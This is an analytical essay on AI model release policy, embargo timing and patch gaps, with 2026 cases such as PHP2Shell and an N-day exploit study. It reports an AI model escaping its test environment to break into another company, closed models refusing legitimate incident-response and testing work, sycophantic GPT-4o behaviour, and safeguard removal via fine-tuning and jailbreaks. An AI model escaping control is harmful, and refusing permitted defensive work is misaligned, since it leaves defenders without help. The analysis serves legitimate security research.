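This result is close to a truism, and Commey calls his results elementary, but it corrects a common way of talking about delay, as if withholding a model slowed everybody equally. It doesn't show that the developer should release the model, because that depends on what release would add. Release raises a group's chance of having the capability after *t* years by e^(−λ*t*), the chance that the group would not have found a substitute by then. After one year at the baseline rates, the increase is 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders. With λ*ₛ*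 at 0.2 and λ*ᴅ* at 1.5, it is 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders.

Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately. They have few skills and little money, and would hardly ever find a substitute for a withheld model, so releasing it gives them nearly its full capability. This explains some of the disagreement over open weights. People can reasonably think that withholding a model achieves little if they worry mainly about foreign intelligence agencies, or that it achieves a lot if they worry about thousands of petty criminals.

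Commey also calculates how quickly sophisticated adversaries must be able to get a substitute for a withheld capability before release becomes the better policy. The threshold depends on how much net harm release would do if they had no other way to get the capability. If that harm equals half the damage they could do with permanent access, then on his simplest assumptions release is better once their average wait for a substitute falls below 34 months. If it equals 80% of that damage, the wait must fall below about eight and a half months. If it equals 100% or more, which opportunistic misuse could cause, release is never better, even if the adversaries already have a substitute.

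His substitution rates include releases by competitors, and here he disagrees with Shevlane and Dafoe. They want researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice is sensible for people who can agree on a rule and keep to it. But Joliot wouldn't join Szilard's pact on fission research partly because he doubted that everyone would keep it, and an AI developer can't make foreign rivals keep to a rule. It has to assume they will release their work anyway, although its own release may encourage rivals to release more.

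### Whether a head start works

Suppose that a defender-first window lasts τ years and that the chosen defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, so that they need 1/μ years on average, and write λ for the adversaries' rate λ*ₛ*. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish before the adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

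The fraction is the chance that the defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

In one of Commey's examples, the window lasts a year, and defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) while adversaries need three months (λ = 4). The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second part is 0.989, so the head start succeeds about 11% of the time. A longer window would hardly help, because the chance of success can never exceed one in nine.

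A more hopeful case has μ at 2.5, λ at 2.2 and a window of half a year. The adversaries then need about five and a half months on average. That is within the range by which open-weight models recently trailed closed ones in tests of hacking ability, though that lag isn't the same as an adversary's wait. The fraction is 0.532, the second part is 0.905, and the chance of success is about 48%. The table shows both cases and some variations. The last row uses Commey's baseline, with the window length that gave the best result there.

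| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Window | Chance that the head start succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 48% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 12 months | 53% |
| 2.4 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 68% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 20.6 months | 72% |

Doubling the six-month window adds only five percentage points, whereas doubling the defenders' speed adds twenty. A developer should therefore probably put less effort into choosing the window's length and more into helping the chosen defenders finish. Commey suggests tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches and the number of important open-source programs defenders have covered.

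The formula describes one typical deployment. If many defenders work at the same rate, 48% is also the average share of them who are ready in time, but everyone outside the chosen group gets nothing until the public release. The formula ignores the value of late protection. Its constant rates are also doubtful, because adversaries who have to train their own model can't do it in the first week, though thieves might have the weights by then. And a single leak could give a substitute to adversaries and defenders everywhere on the same day, which Commey's assumption of independent waiting times rules out.

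### Which policy comes out best

To compare whole policies, Commey adds estimates of everyday benefits, opportunistic misuse and losses that nobody can undo once copies of the weights circulate. The four policies are controlled access, a defender-first window followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated adversaries can strip the safeguards from open weights, but in his baseline the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. They also reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

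Each policy is best under some conditions. Minimal restrictions are best when misuse is very low, because safeguards then mainly hinder legitimate users. Open weights with safeguards are best when misuse is moderate, and the window is best when it is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. At the baseline, the window is slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey capped the length at two, so he warns against treating this as a recommendation.

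He then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, and repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | How the share changes with the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% with wide ranges |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% with wide ranges |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% with narrow ranges, 32.3% with wide ones |
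| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 0.5% with narrow ranges, 10.6% with wide ones |

Each share in the table is the percentage of combinations in which an option came first, and Commey chose which combinations to include. The 44% in the first row is therefore not the probability that developers should release their weights with safeguards. The shares depend on the ranges he chose, and controlled access wins four times as often with his wide ranges as with his narrow ones. Many of the wins are also tiny. In 118 of the 642 cases where the window came first, it led by less than 0.01, compared with a typical lead of 0.227.

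How often controlled access wins depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. It wins 25.3% of the cases where adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those where they are fastest, but its share ranges from 2.5% where opportunistic misuse is lowest to 38.2% where it is highest. The share also depends heavily on how large the everyday benefits of release are, and Commey kept the order of the policies by benefit fixed throughout, which he calls his most consequential assumption. A government that knew exactly how fast China could match an American model would still need estimates of opportunistic misuse and the everyday benefits of release, which matter more.

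### What nobody has measured

All of Commey's inputs are illustrative. He lists six quantities that a real decision would need and that nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long ordinary defenders take, and what it costs them to do so legally;
- how long defenders need to turn access to a model into working protection;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
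- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders involved, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into attacks or into protection;
- how often the safeguards on closed models block legitimate defensive work, and how long it takes to get an exemption.

In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, were investigating a break-in to their own systems. The commercial models they tried refused to examine the intruder's commands, so they finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. This is only an anecdote, and nobody knows how often this happens.

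Project Glasswing does not supply the third quantity, the time defenders need to put protection in place. Anthropic reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, and most of the reported ones were still waiting. It also leaves out the time users take to install a patch. Treating two weeks as the full time would make μ about 26 a year, and with λ at 2.2, a six-month window would then succeed 92% of the time.

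## Disclosing software flaws: embargoes, patches and rediscovery

Premise 4 is that someone fixes the flaws examiners find, and does so in time. The maker has to write a fix before attackers find the flaw on their own, and users have to install the fix before attackers learn about the flaw from it. The volunteers who asked Anthropic to slow down were struggling to write fixes fast enough. Software is the best field for testing the premise, because people keep dated records of reports, patches and attacks.

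### Three ways to disclose a flaw

In the early 1990s, software makers often did nothing for months or years about flaws that people reported privately. Some of these people turned to full disclosure and immediately published everything they knew on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993. They assumed that capable attackers already knew about most flaws or soon would, so publication would mainly inform users and embarrass the maker into acting. Users could at least switch off the faulty program. But if attackers didn't already know about a flaw, publication revealed it to all of them before a fix existed.

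Coordinated disclosure became the usual compromise. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws, made 90 days a common deadline, while CERT/CC normally allows 45. The finder publishes at the deadline even if there is no patch. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises people who maintain PHP software to stay quiet about a flaw until a fixed version exists, because publishing the details gives them to every attacker. This advice assumes that attackers don't already have the details and probably won't find them during the embargo. When Project Zero learns that attackers are already using a flaw, it allows only seven days.

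Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, often fix a flaw in the public source code without mentioning that it affects security. They reason that nearly any mistake in the kernel might help some attacker, so they treat security flaws like other bugs and repair them all quickly. Each new version of the kernel contains more than 10,000 changes. Attackers can read every one, but the developers count on nobody noticing which few matter for security until users have had time to update.

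### How rediscovery limits an embargo

Suppose that attackers independently find a certain flaw at a constant rate of *r* a day, and that the embargo lasts *T* days and ends with a fix. The chance that an attacker has the flaw before the embargo ends is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The average number of days for which an attacker can secretly use it is

*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*,

which is close to *rT*²/2 when rediscovery is unlikely. The square is there because a longer embargo does harm in two ways. Doubling its length makes rediscovery about twice as likely, and it also gives the attacker about twice as long to use the flaw. Halving the embargo therefore cuts the secret exposure to about a quarter, provided that the fix is ready in time.

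Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the rate of rediscovery, mainly to inform the debate over whether intelligence agencies should keep flaws secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. The flaws stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years after the group first found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. It estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

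The two estimates differ partly because the researchers sampled different flaws. A group that builds exploits for its own use wants flaws that others are unlikely to find, whereas companies such as Google pay rewards that attract many people to the same code. Both studies also missed some rediscoveries. Ablon and Bogart couldn't see what other secretive groups had found. Herr and his colleagues mostly counted duplicates from before a fix, because people rarely report a flaw after the vendor has fixed it.

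The table applies the formula to both estimates and to a hypothetical case in which someone rediscovers the flaw every 30 days on average. It compares a 90-day embargo with a 14-day embargo, the maximum on the private mailing list for Linux distributors.

| Rate of rediscovery | Found within 14 days | Found within 90 days | Average secret exposure, 14-day embargo | Average secret exposure, 90-day embargo |
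|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND exploits, 2017) | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.02 days | 0.6 days |
| 20% in 90 days (Android, 2017) | 3.4% | 20% | 0.2 days | 9.3 days |
| Every 30 days on average (invented) | 37% | 95% | 2.8 days | 61.5 days |

The table counts everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker, which exaggerates the danger. If only one in ten were hostile, the 61.5 days in the last row would fall to about 12. Still, the table shows why 90 days seemed reasonable in 2017 and might not now. At the RAND rate, a company can take three months over a careful fix at almost no risk. If rediscovery takes a month, an attacker will probably have the flaw for most of the embargo, and users who could have protected themselves won't know about it.

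### What maintainers report in 2026

By spring 2026, many maintainers thought they were much closer to the last row. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source programs. He was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model was "trivially discoverable by others", and to stop handling such flaws under embargo, because of the growing number of reports and the risk that details would come out early. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports seemed to agree, including those of the Linux kernel and of three widely used programs that look up internet addresses. Linus Torvalds had complained three days earlier that people were finding the same kernel flaws with the same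 tools and repeatedly reporting them to a private list.

A broken embargo that spring showed how normal Linux practice can fail. Copy Fail was a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. After it became public, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim realised the fixes for it weren't enough. According to the programmer Jeff Kaufman's blog, Kim followed that practice by posting a further fix in public and explaining its importance only to a closed list of security engineers, who agreed to keep quiet for a few days. Someone else noticed the change, worked out what it was for and published an explanation, which ended the embargo.

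Kaufman thinks that AI undermines both quiet fixing and long embargoes. Asking a model to check every change to a program for security significance is now cheap, and it pays off more often because more of the changes are security fixes. As for long embargoes, he notes that another researcher independently reported one of the same flaws nine hours after Kim. He favours very short embargoes, which AI may make practical by helping defenders work faster too. (Copy Fail had probably also drawn unusual attention to that part of the kernel, so nine hours is unlikely to be typical.)

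On the oss-security mailing list, one objection to the proposal to drop embargoes was that small projects see fewer duplicate finds. This is to be expected, because hundreds of people run their tools on the Linux kernel and hardly anyone runs them on an obscure library. How a flaw was found is also an imperfect guide to how easily others will find it. A flaw that only the strongest restricted model can find may stay secret until attackers get a comparable model, while a flaw that a person finds by chance may be one that any cheap model would notice.

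Maintainers could estimate rediscovery from their own records instead of using a general rule. If 8 of 40 unfixed flaws get a second report within a month, for example, the monthly rate of rediscovery is about 20%, and other people would probably find nearly half of the flaws before a 90-day embargo ended. That figure would cover only people who report what they find. Criminals don't, but they can use many of the same tools, so a project that gets many duplicate reports has reason to worry that criminals are finding the flaws too. Nobody has published a 2026 estimate to compare with the two from 2017. Stories of simultaneous discovery can't replace one, because people remember coincidences and don't write to mailing lists about flaws that nobody else found.

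### From patch to exploit

Even if an embargo holds until the end, the patch gap follows. Working backwards from a patch to an exploit used to be slow and required specialists. WannaCry, the worm that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

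In June, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much AI models shorten the time it takes to turn a security fix into an exploit. The researchers gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs in web pages. Mozilla puts such fixes in its public source code before it sends them to users, and the median wait for these 18 was 19 days. The experiment therefore also tested whether developers can still quietly fix flaws in public code. The models saw the changed code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They had no internet access and no description of the flaw.

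Claude Mythos Preview first had to make the old version crash in a way that the new one didn't, to prove it had located the flaw. It did this for 14 of the 18 fixes, the first in about 12 minutes. It then had to read a secret file that code running in the engine shouldn't be able to reach. It produced eight working exploits in roughly 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, so an attacker who had started when that fix became visible would have had an exploit 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards off, produced two working exploits.

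Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, so for 21 patches to the Windows kernel the models had to compare the compiled programs from before and after each patch, with help from Microsoft's short advisories. Only Mythos Preview made exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It made 8, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Keeping the source code secret didn't stop it, although the two tests are too different to show how much the secrecy slowed it down. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those.

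Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The researchers used old patches, and they ran the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other defences. The reported times come from the fastest of three attempts. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also point out that an attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit used to be the slowest step because it took expert labour, and Firefox, which updates itself, is close to the best case for defenders. A typical schedule for automatic Windows updates takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers and forces a restart only on day 11.

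Criminals can move about as fast as the laboratory results suggest. In July, the developers of WordPress, a popular program for running websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let strangers take over a site without a password. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were already trying to use the flaw about an hour and a half later, when few administrators had read the advisory.

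### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its core developers saw the first signs of a flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness, and nobody had yet shown how an attacker could use the flaw. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) admits this was a "structural failure" and blames it on a lack of resources and the team's habit of deciding by consensus. The team also had no outside researcher threatening to publish the flaw after 90 days.

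On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP, reported a way to use the flaw to take control of a web server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The coincidence is a little less surprising because Calif was working through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). The fix immediately became the foundation's top priority, and the public release came 71 days later.

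Much of that time went into coordination. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a member of the foundation's security staff explained in an interview that the project publishes only source code, which Linux distributors and others turn into the PHP that people install. Hosting companies then have to update their servers. The team also arranged fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic on its way to websites, prepared rules to block attacks on sites that hadn't yet updated. By the end, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

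One of them was Chainguard, which supplies ready-built open-source software. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the flaw itself, using its own tools and an AI model with a basic prompt. It got the full details the next day. If his account is right, the news that PHP had a serious flaw had become almost as sensitive as the details. The rate of rediscovery jumps when people learn where to look, whereas the formula assumes it is constant.

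On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the reference numbers of two related flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, began circulating online, so the public knew where to look. Calif also posted a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the foundation brought the release forward by a day but couldn't release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. Chainguard published its own fixed versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the new release time.

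*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Lorenc defended his decision by saying that his company had found the flaw easily, that much was already public, and that other vendors had reported attackers using it. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation, replied that those reports described only people probing for the flaw, and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes sides with the foundation because somebody is always probing, and an embargo that ended whenever they did would be worthless. Lorenc's point about how easily the flaw was found is stronger than his point about the vendors' reports, because attackers could have repeated Chainguard's search. But Chainguard's early release also helped attackers, who could compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw while most users still had no patch.

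Some attackers had started before the public leak. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that Amazon saw an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. Whittaker (2026) infers in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. When so many people have been told about the flaws, those keeping them secret can't easily tell which happened.

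The feared wave of break-ins had not come by the end of October. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks using decoy computers, had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 internet addresses by 28 October. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists only two successes, both by the same attacker against the company's own deliberately vulnerable decoys. In late October, Sanabria, a security analyst, had seen no breaches and thought that none of the publicly available exploits worked.

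Whittaker attributes the low number of successful attacks to both the embargo, which he thinks largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting these flaws. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Hundreds of websites went offline on release day as a precaution, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The low number of successful attacks doesn't settle the question, because the precautions may have helped keep it low. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of them was left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

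### Systems that cannot patch quickly

Shorter embargoes make sense for a program whose developers can write a fix in days and deliver it automatically. The secret then has less time to leak, and an attacker who rediscovers the flaw has less time to use it. Shorter embargoes also suit maintainers who receive the same report from five people, since organising secrecy takes time they could spend on repairs. But a one-week deadline would not have produced a sound fix for PHP. Its developers had to find every place where the same mistake occurred, and even after 71 days they had missed something.

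Dropping the embargo altogether creates another problem when a project develops its fix in public, because the patch gap then begins with the first visible change, before distributors have packaged anything. The Firefox test suggests that attackers can now use the days this gives them, so a project that works without secrecy needs to fix the flaw and release the patch almost at the same time.

A shorter embargo also doesn't reduce the time users take to install a fix. If a hospital updates a device twice a year, the device stays unpatched for an average of three months after a fix appears, whether the embargo lasted 14 days or 90. When attackers needed a month or more to turn a patch into an exploit, the device was protected for part of that time. If they need only hours, it is exposed for almost all of it. Xiao and colleagues expect this problem to affect industrial control systems and medical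 devices, because many of them allow updates only at fixed times or depend on a single supplier.

Many PHP installations have the same problem. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions the project no longer supports. Some of those may not have been vulnerable, and some could get fixes from a distributor. Even so, the security group Cisco Talos estimated about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Sanabria adds that old home routers and storage devices also contain PHP, which he considers low risk as long as strangers can't reach them from the internet.

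Some companies do manage to get nearly all servers patched. cPanel sells software for managing web servers, and in April 2026 it released a fix for a serious flaw about 28 hours after confirming a report. Over 98% of servers have an updated version, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). But attackers had apparently found the flaw first. One hosting company says it had seen attempts to use it from 23 February, 64 days before cPanel announced it, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026).

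Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that disclosure should become a coordinated national and international effort in which governments and infrastructure operators help get patches installed. In the summary of her article, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, she also warns about old, unsupported systems. The PHP filtering rules are a modest example of how to help owners who can't patch in time. Cloudflare and others could prepare them before release day only because they had advance notice, and a very short embargo would leave less time for such work. For a router that nobody will ever update, the length of the embargo hardly matters unless someone uses the time to block the attack elsewhere or take the router offline.

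## Releasing AI model weights

Publishing a model's weights creates much the same problem as selling a router that nobody will update. Most router owners would accept a fix if it reached them, but people who downloaded an AI model to attack others will prefer to keep the version that helps them.

### Whether weights are a key, a design or a tool

Model weights are as expensive to replace as a system's design. Changing a lock makes a stolen key useless, but a stolen model works just as well after the original weights are replaced.

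Model weights are closest to a tool, because someone who has them can run the model on rented computers. People can also copy them for almost nothing. A design, by contrast, only describes something. Knowing how AES works doesn't let anyone read an encrypted message, and the young physicists at Livermore who designed a bomb couldn't have built it without plutonium.

Some of Kerckhoffs's reasoning still applies. He assumed that the enemy would capture anything that many people carried, and an AI developer should likewise plan for its weights to leak. He also required that a system be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. A model meets that requirement if someone who has its weights and can alter them still can't do serious harm with it. Many models meet it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about releasing the most capable models but calls open-weight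 models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A model that can write exploits for popular software doesn't meet the requirement, at least until someone fixes the software.

Kerckhoffs was trying to protect the people who use a system. A hospital that uses an AI model may want to know whether the model contains a backdoor, or whether a malicious email could take control of it. Published weights help the hospital just as a published design helps a cipher's users. They do less to protect people who never use the model but could become targets of someone who does.

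### What outsiders can examine, and what release gives up

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, downloaded them and ran the model on its own servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. It then tried to hijack the model through the emails, calendar entries and documents the model read, but none of the publicly known attacks worked.

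CAISI had to use non-public versions of closed American models, with some safeguards switched off, to compare their full capabilities with GLM-5.2's. Private organisations may not have that option. SaferAI, a nonprofit, could not finish its hacking tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

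| | Hosted service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can study the model's internal calculations | Only if the developer arranges it | Yes |
| Outsiders can test the model without safeguards | Only if the developer allows it | Yes |
| Outsiders can repeat a test later on the same model | Only while the developer keeps it available and unchanged | Yes |
| Outsiders can inspect the training data | Only if the developer publishes it | Only if the developer publishes it |
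| The developer can watch for misuse and ban users | Yes | No |
| The developer can correct a flaw in every copy | Yes | No, users have to install the new version |
| The developer can withdraw the model | Yes | No |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a developer withdrawing a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chat service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. The example also shows that outsiders can find some serious flaws without the weights.

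Products built on an open model may inherit its flaws. In a framework they wrote with Z.ai, Tse and colleagues warn that many applications depend on a few open models, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

Developers don't fully control closed models either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. The nonprofit FAR.AI has found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, ways of wording a request that get past a model's refusals on almost any subject, in closed models from xAI and Google. A company that offers fine-tuning can still inspect the training examples, ban the customer or close the service, but nobody can do any of this to a person who fine-tunes a downloaded copy at home. Gomes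 therefore goes too far in concluding that restricting weights leaves the more basic weakness untouched.

### Building safety into the weights

People who download a model can run it without the developer's filters, so any lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. Trained refusals are in the weights, but they are easy to remove. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute that Gomes cites, a few minutes of further training on a few dozen examples was enough. Refusal training teaches a model when to withhold information but leaves that information in the weights.

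Models acquire most of their knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, when they process trillions of word fragments, and this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Some researchers therefore remove dangerous material from the text before training, so that there is less of it for anyone to extract from the finished model. Of the safeguards developers have tried on open weights, this comes closest to a cipher that stays secure even when an enemy knows how it works.

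Casper and colleagues report mixed results from filtering training data. Several teams greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological hazards this way, but another team found that its own version didn't work on gpt-oss. One method needed less than 1% as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes an entire scientific field. It is much less effective at preventing general habits such as rudeness, or at keeping a model from learning a narrow topic when the rest of the field stays in the training data.

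Filtering is least promising for preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws couldn't help a maintainer fix one. Even where filtering works, Casper and colleagues expect that someone with enough examples and computing power can always teach a model what its developer left out. At best, a developer can make this take more resources than most attackers have. Cryptographers can calculate how much work it would take to try every key, but nobody can calculate in advance how much work it would take to teach a model the missing knowledge.

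### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model's weights delays access to its abilities only until somebody else releases an equally good open model. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay for hacking ability. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

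One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst with little security knowledge could attempt the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 were meant for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

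Another part tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines and divided the attack into 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so a real attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

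The open models were much cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably get less far. Anyone can rent the use of an open model from a company that hosts it, so these prices suggest that misuse of the largest open models won't be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Tse and colleagues think it will be, because running these models takes so much computing power.

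A lag in months can be misleading when progress is uneven. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 fell far short of them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. AISI warned that its measurement couldn't predict how soon open models would make the same jump.

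In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Barry used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, not AISI's tests, so the estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. On an index of general ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. He adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

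### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, there were reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of technology companies responded with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft had organised. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic didn't sign, and Amodei published his reply on 27 July.

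| The letter's claim | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail | All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing |
| Relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition | Open weights do widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses |
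| Open weights let many people examine a model, find its flaws and develop safeguards | They don't necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Broad access to capabilities helps defenders more than attackers | The opposite is at least as likely, and biology is a worrying case |
| Distillation is a normal technique that policymakers shouldn't confuse with misappropriation | Governments should stop it on an industrial scale, with targeted measures |

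Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers for the same purpose. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open ones compete with them. Amodei favours measures that would slow some of his rivals, including keeping advanced chips out of China. He says he has never aimed to protect American AI companies from competition. He also opposes a ban on open-weight models, partly because a rule for American businesses wouldn't stop criminals from using them.

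The two positions on safeguards are closer than they sound. The passage Willison quotes says only that open weights allow outsiders to develop safeguards, which is true. However, a new safeguard doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who runs the model without it.

The disagreement about attackers and defenders is again about premise 2. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone produce a biological weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The letter's claim is more plausible for software, although the shortage of people to write and install fixes weakens it even there. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can show what a model can do, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast hospitals will install patches, which testing can't show.

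Gomes also supports the letter's side, but he argues that restrictions move activity to places where nobody supervises it. He cites smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people get around restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions lead to more attacks, which is what matters for security.

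### The break-in at Hugging Face

A closed AI model from the American company OpenAI carried out the break-in that Hugging Face investigated in July 2026. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into another company's systems. After closed American models declined to help clear up the damage, Hugging Face used an open Chinese one, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* identifies as GLM-5.2.

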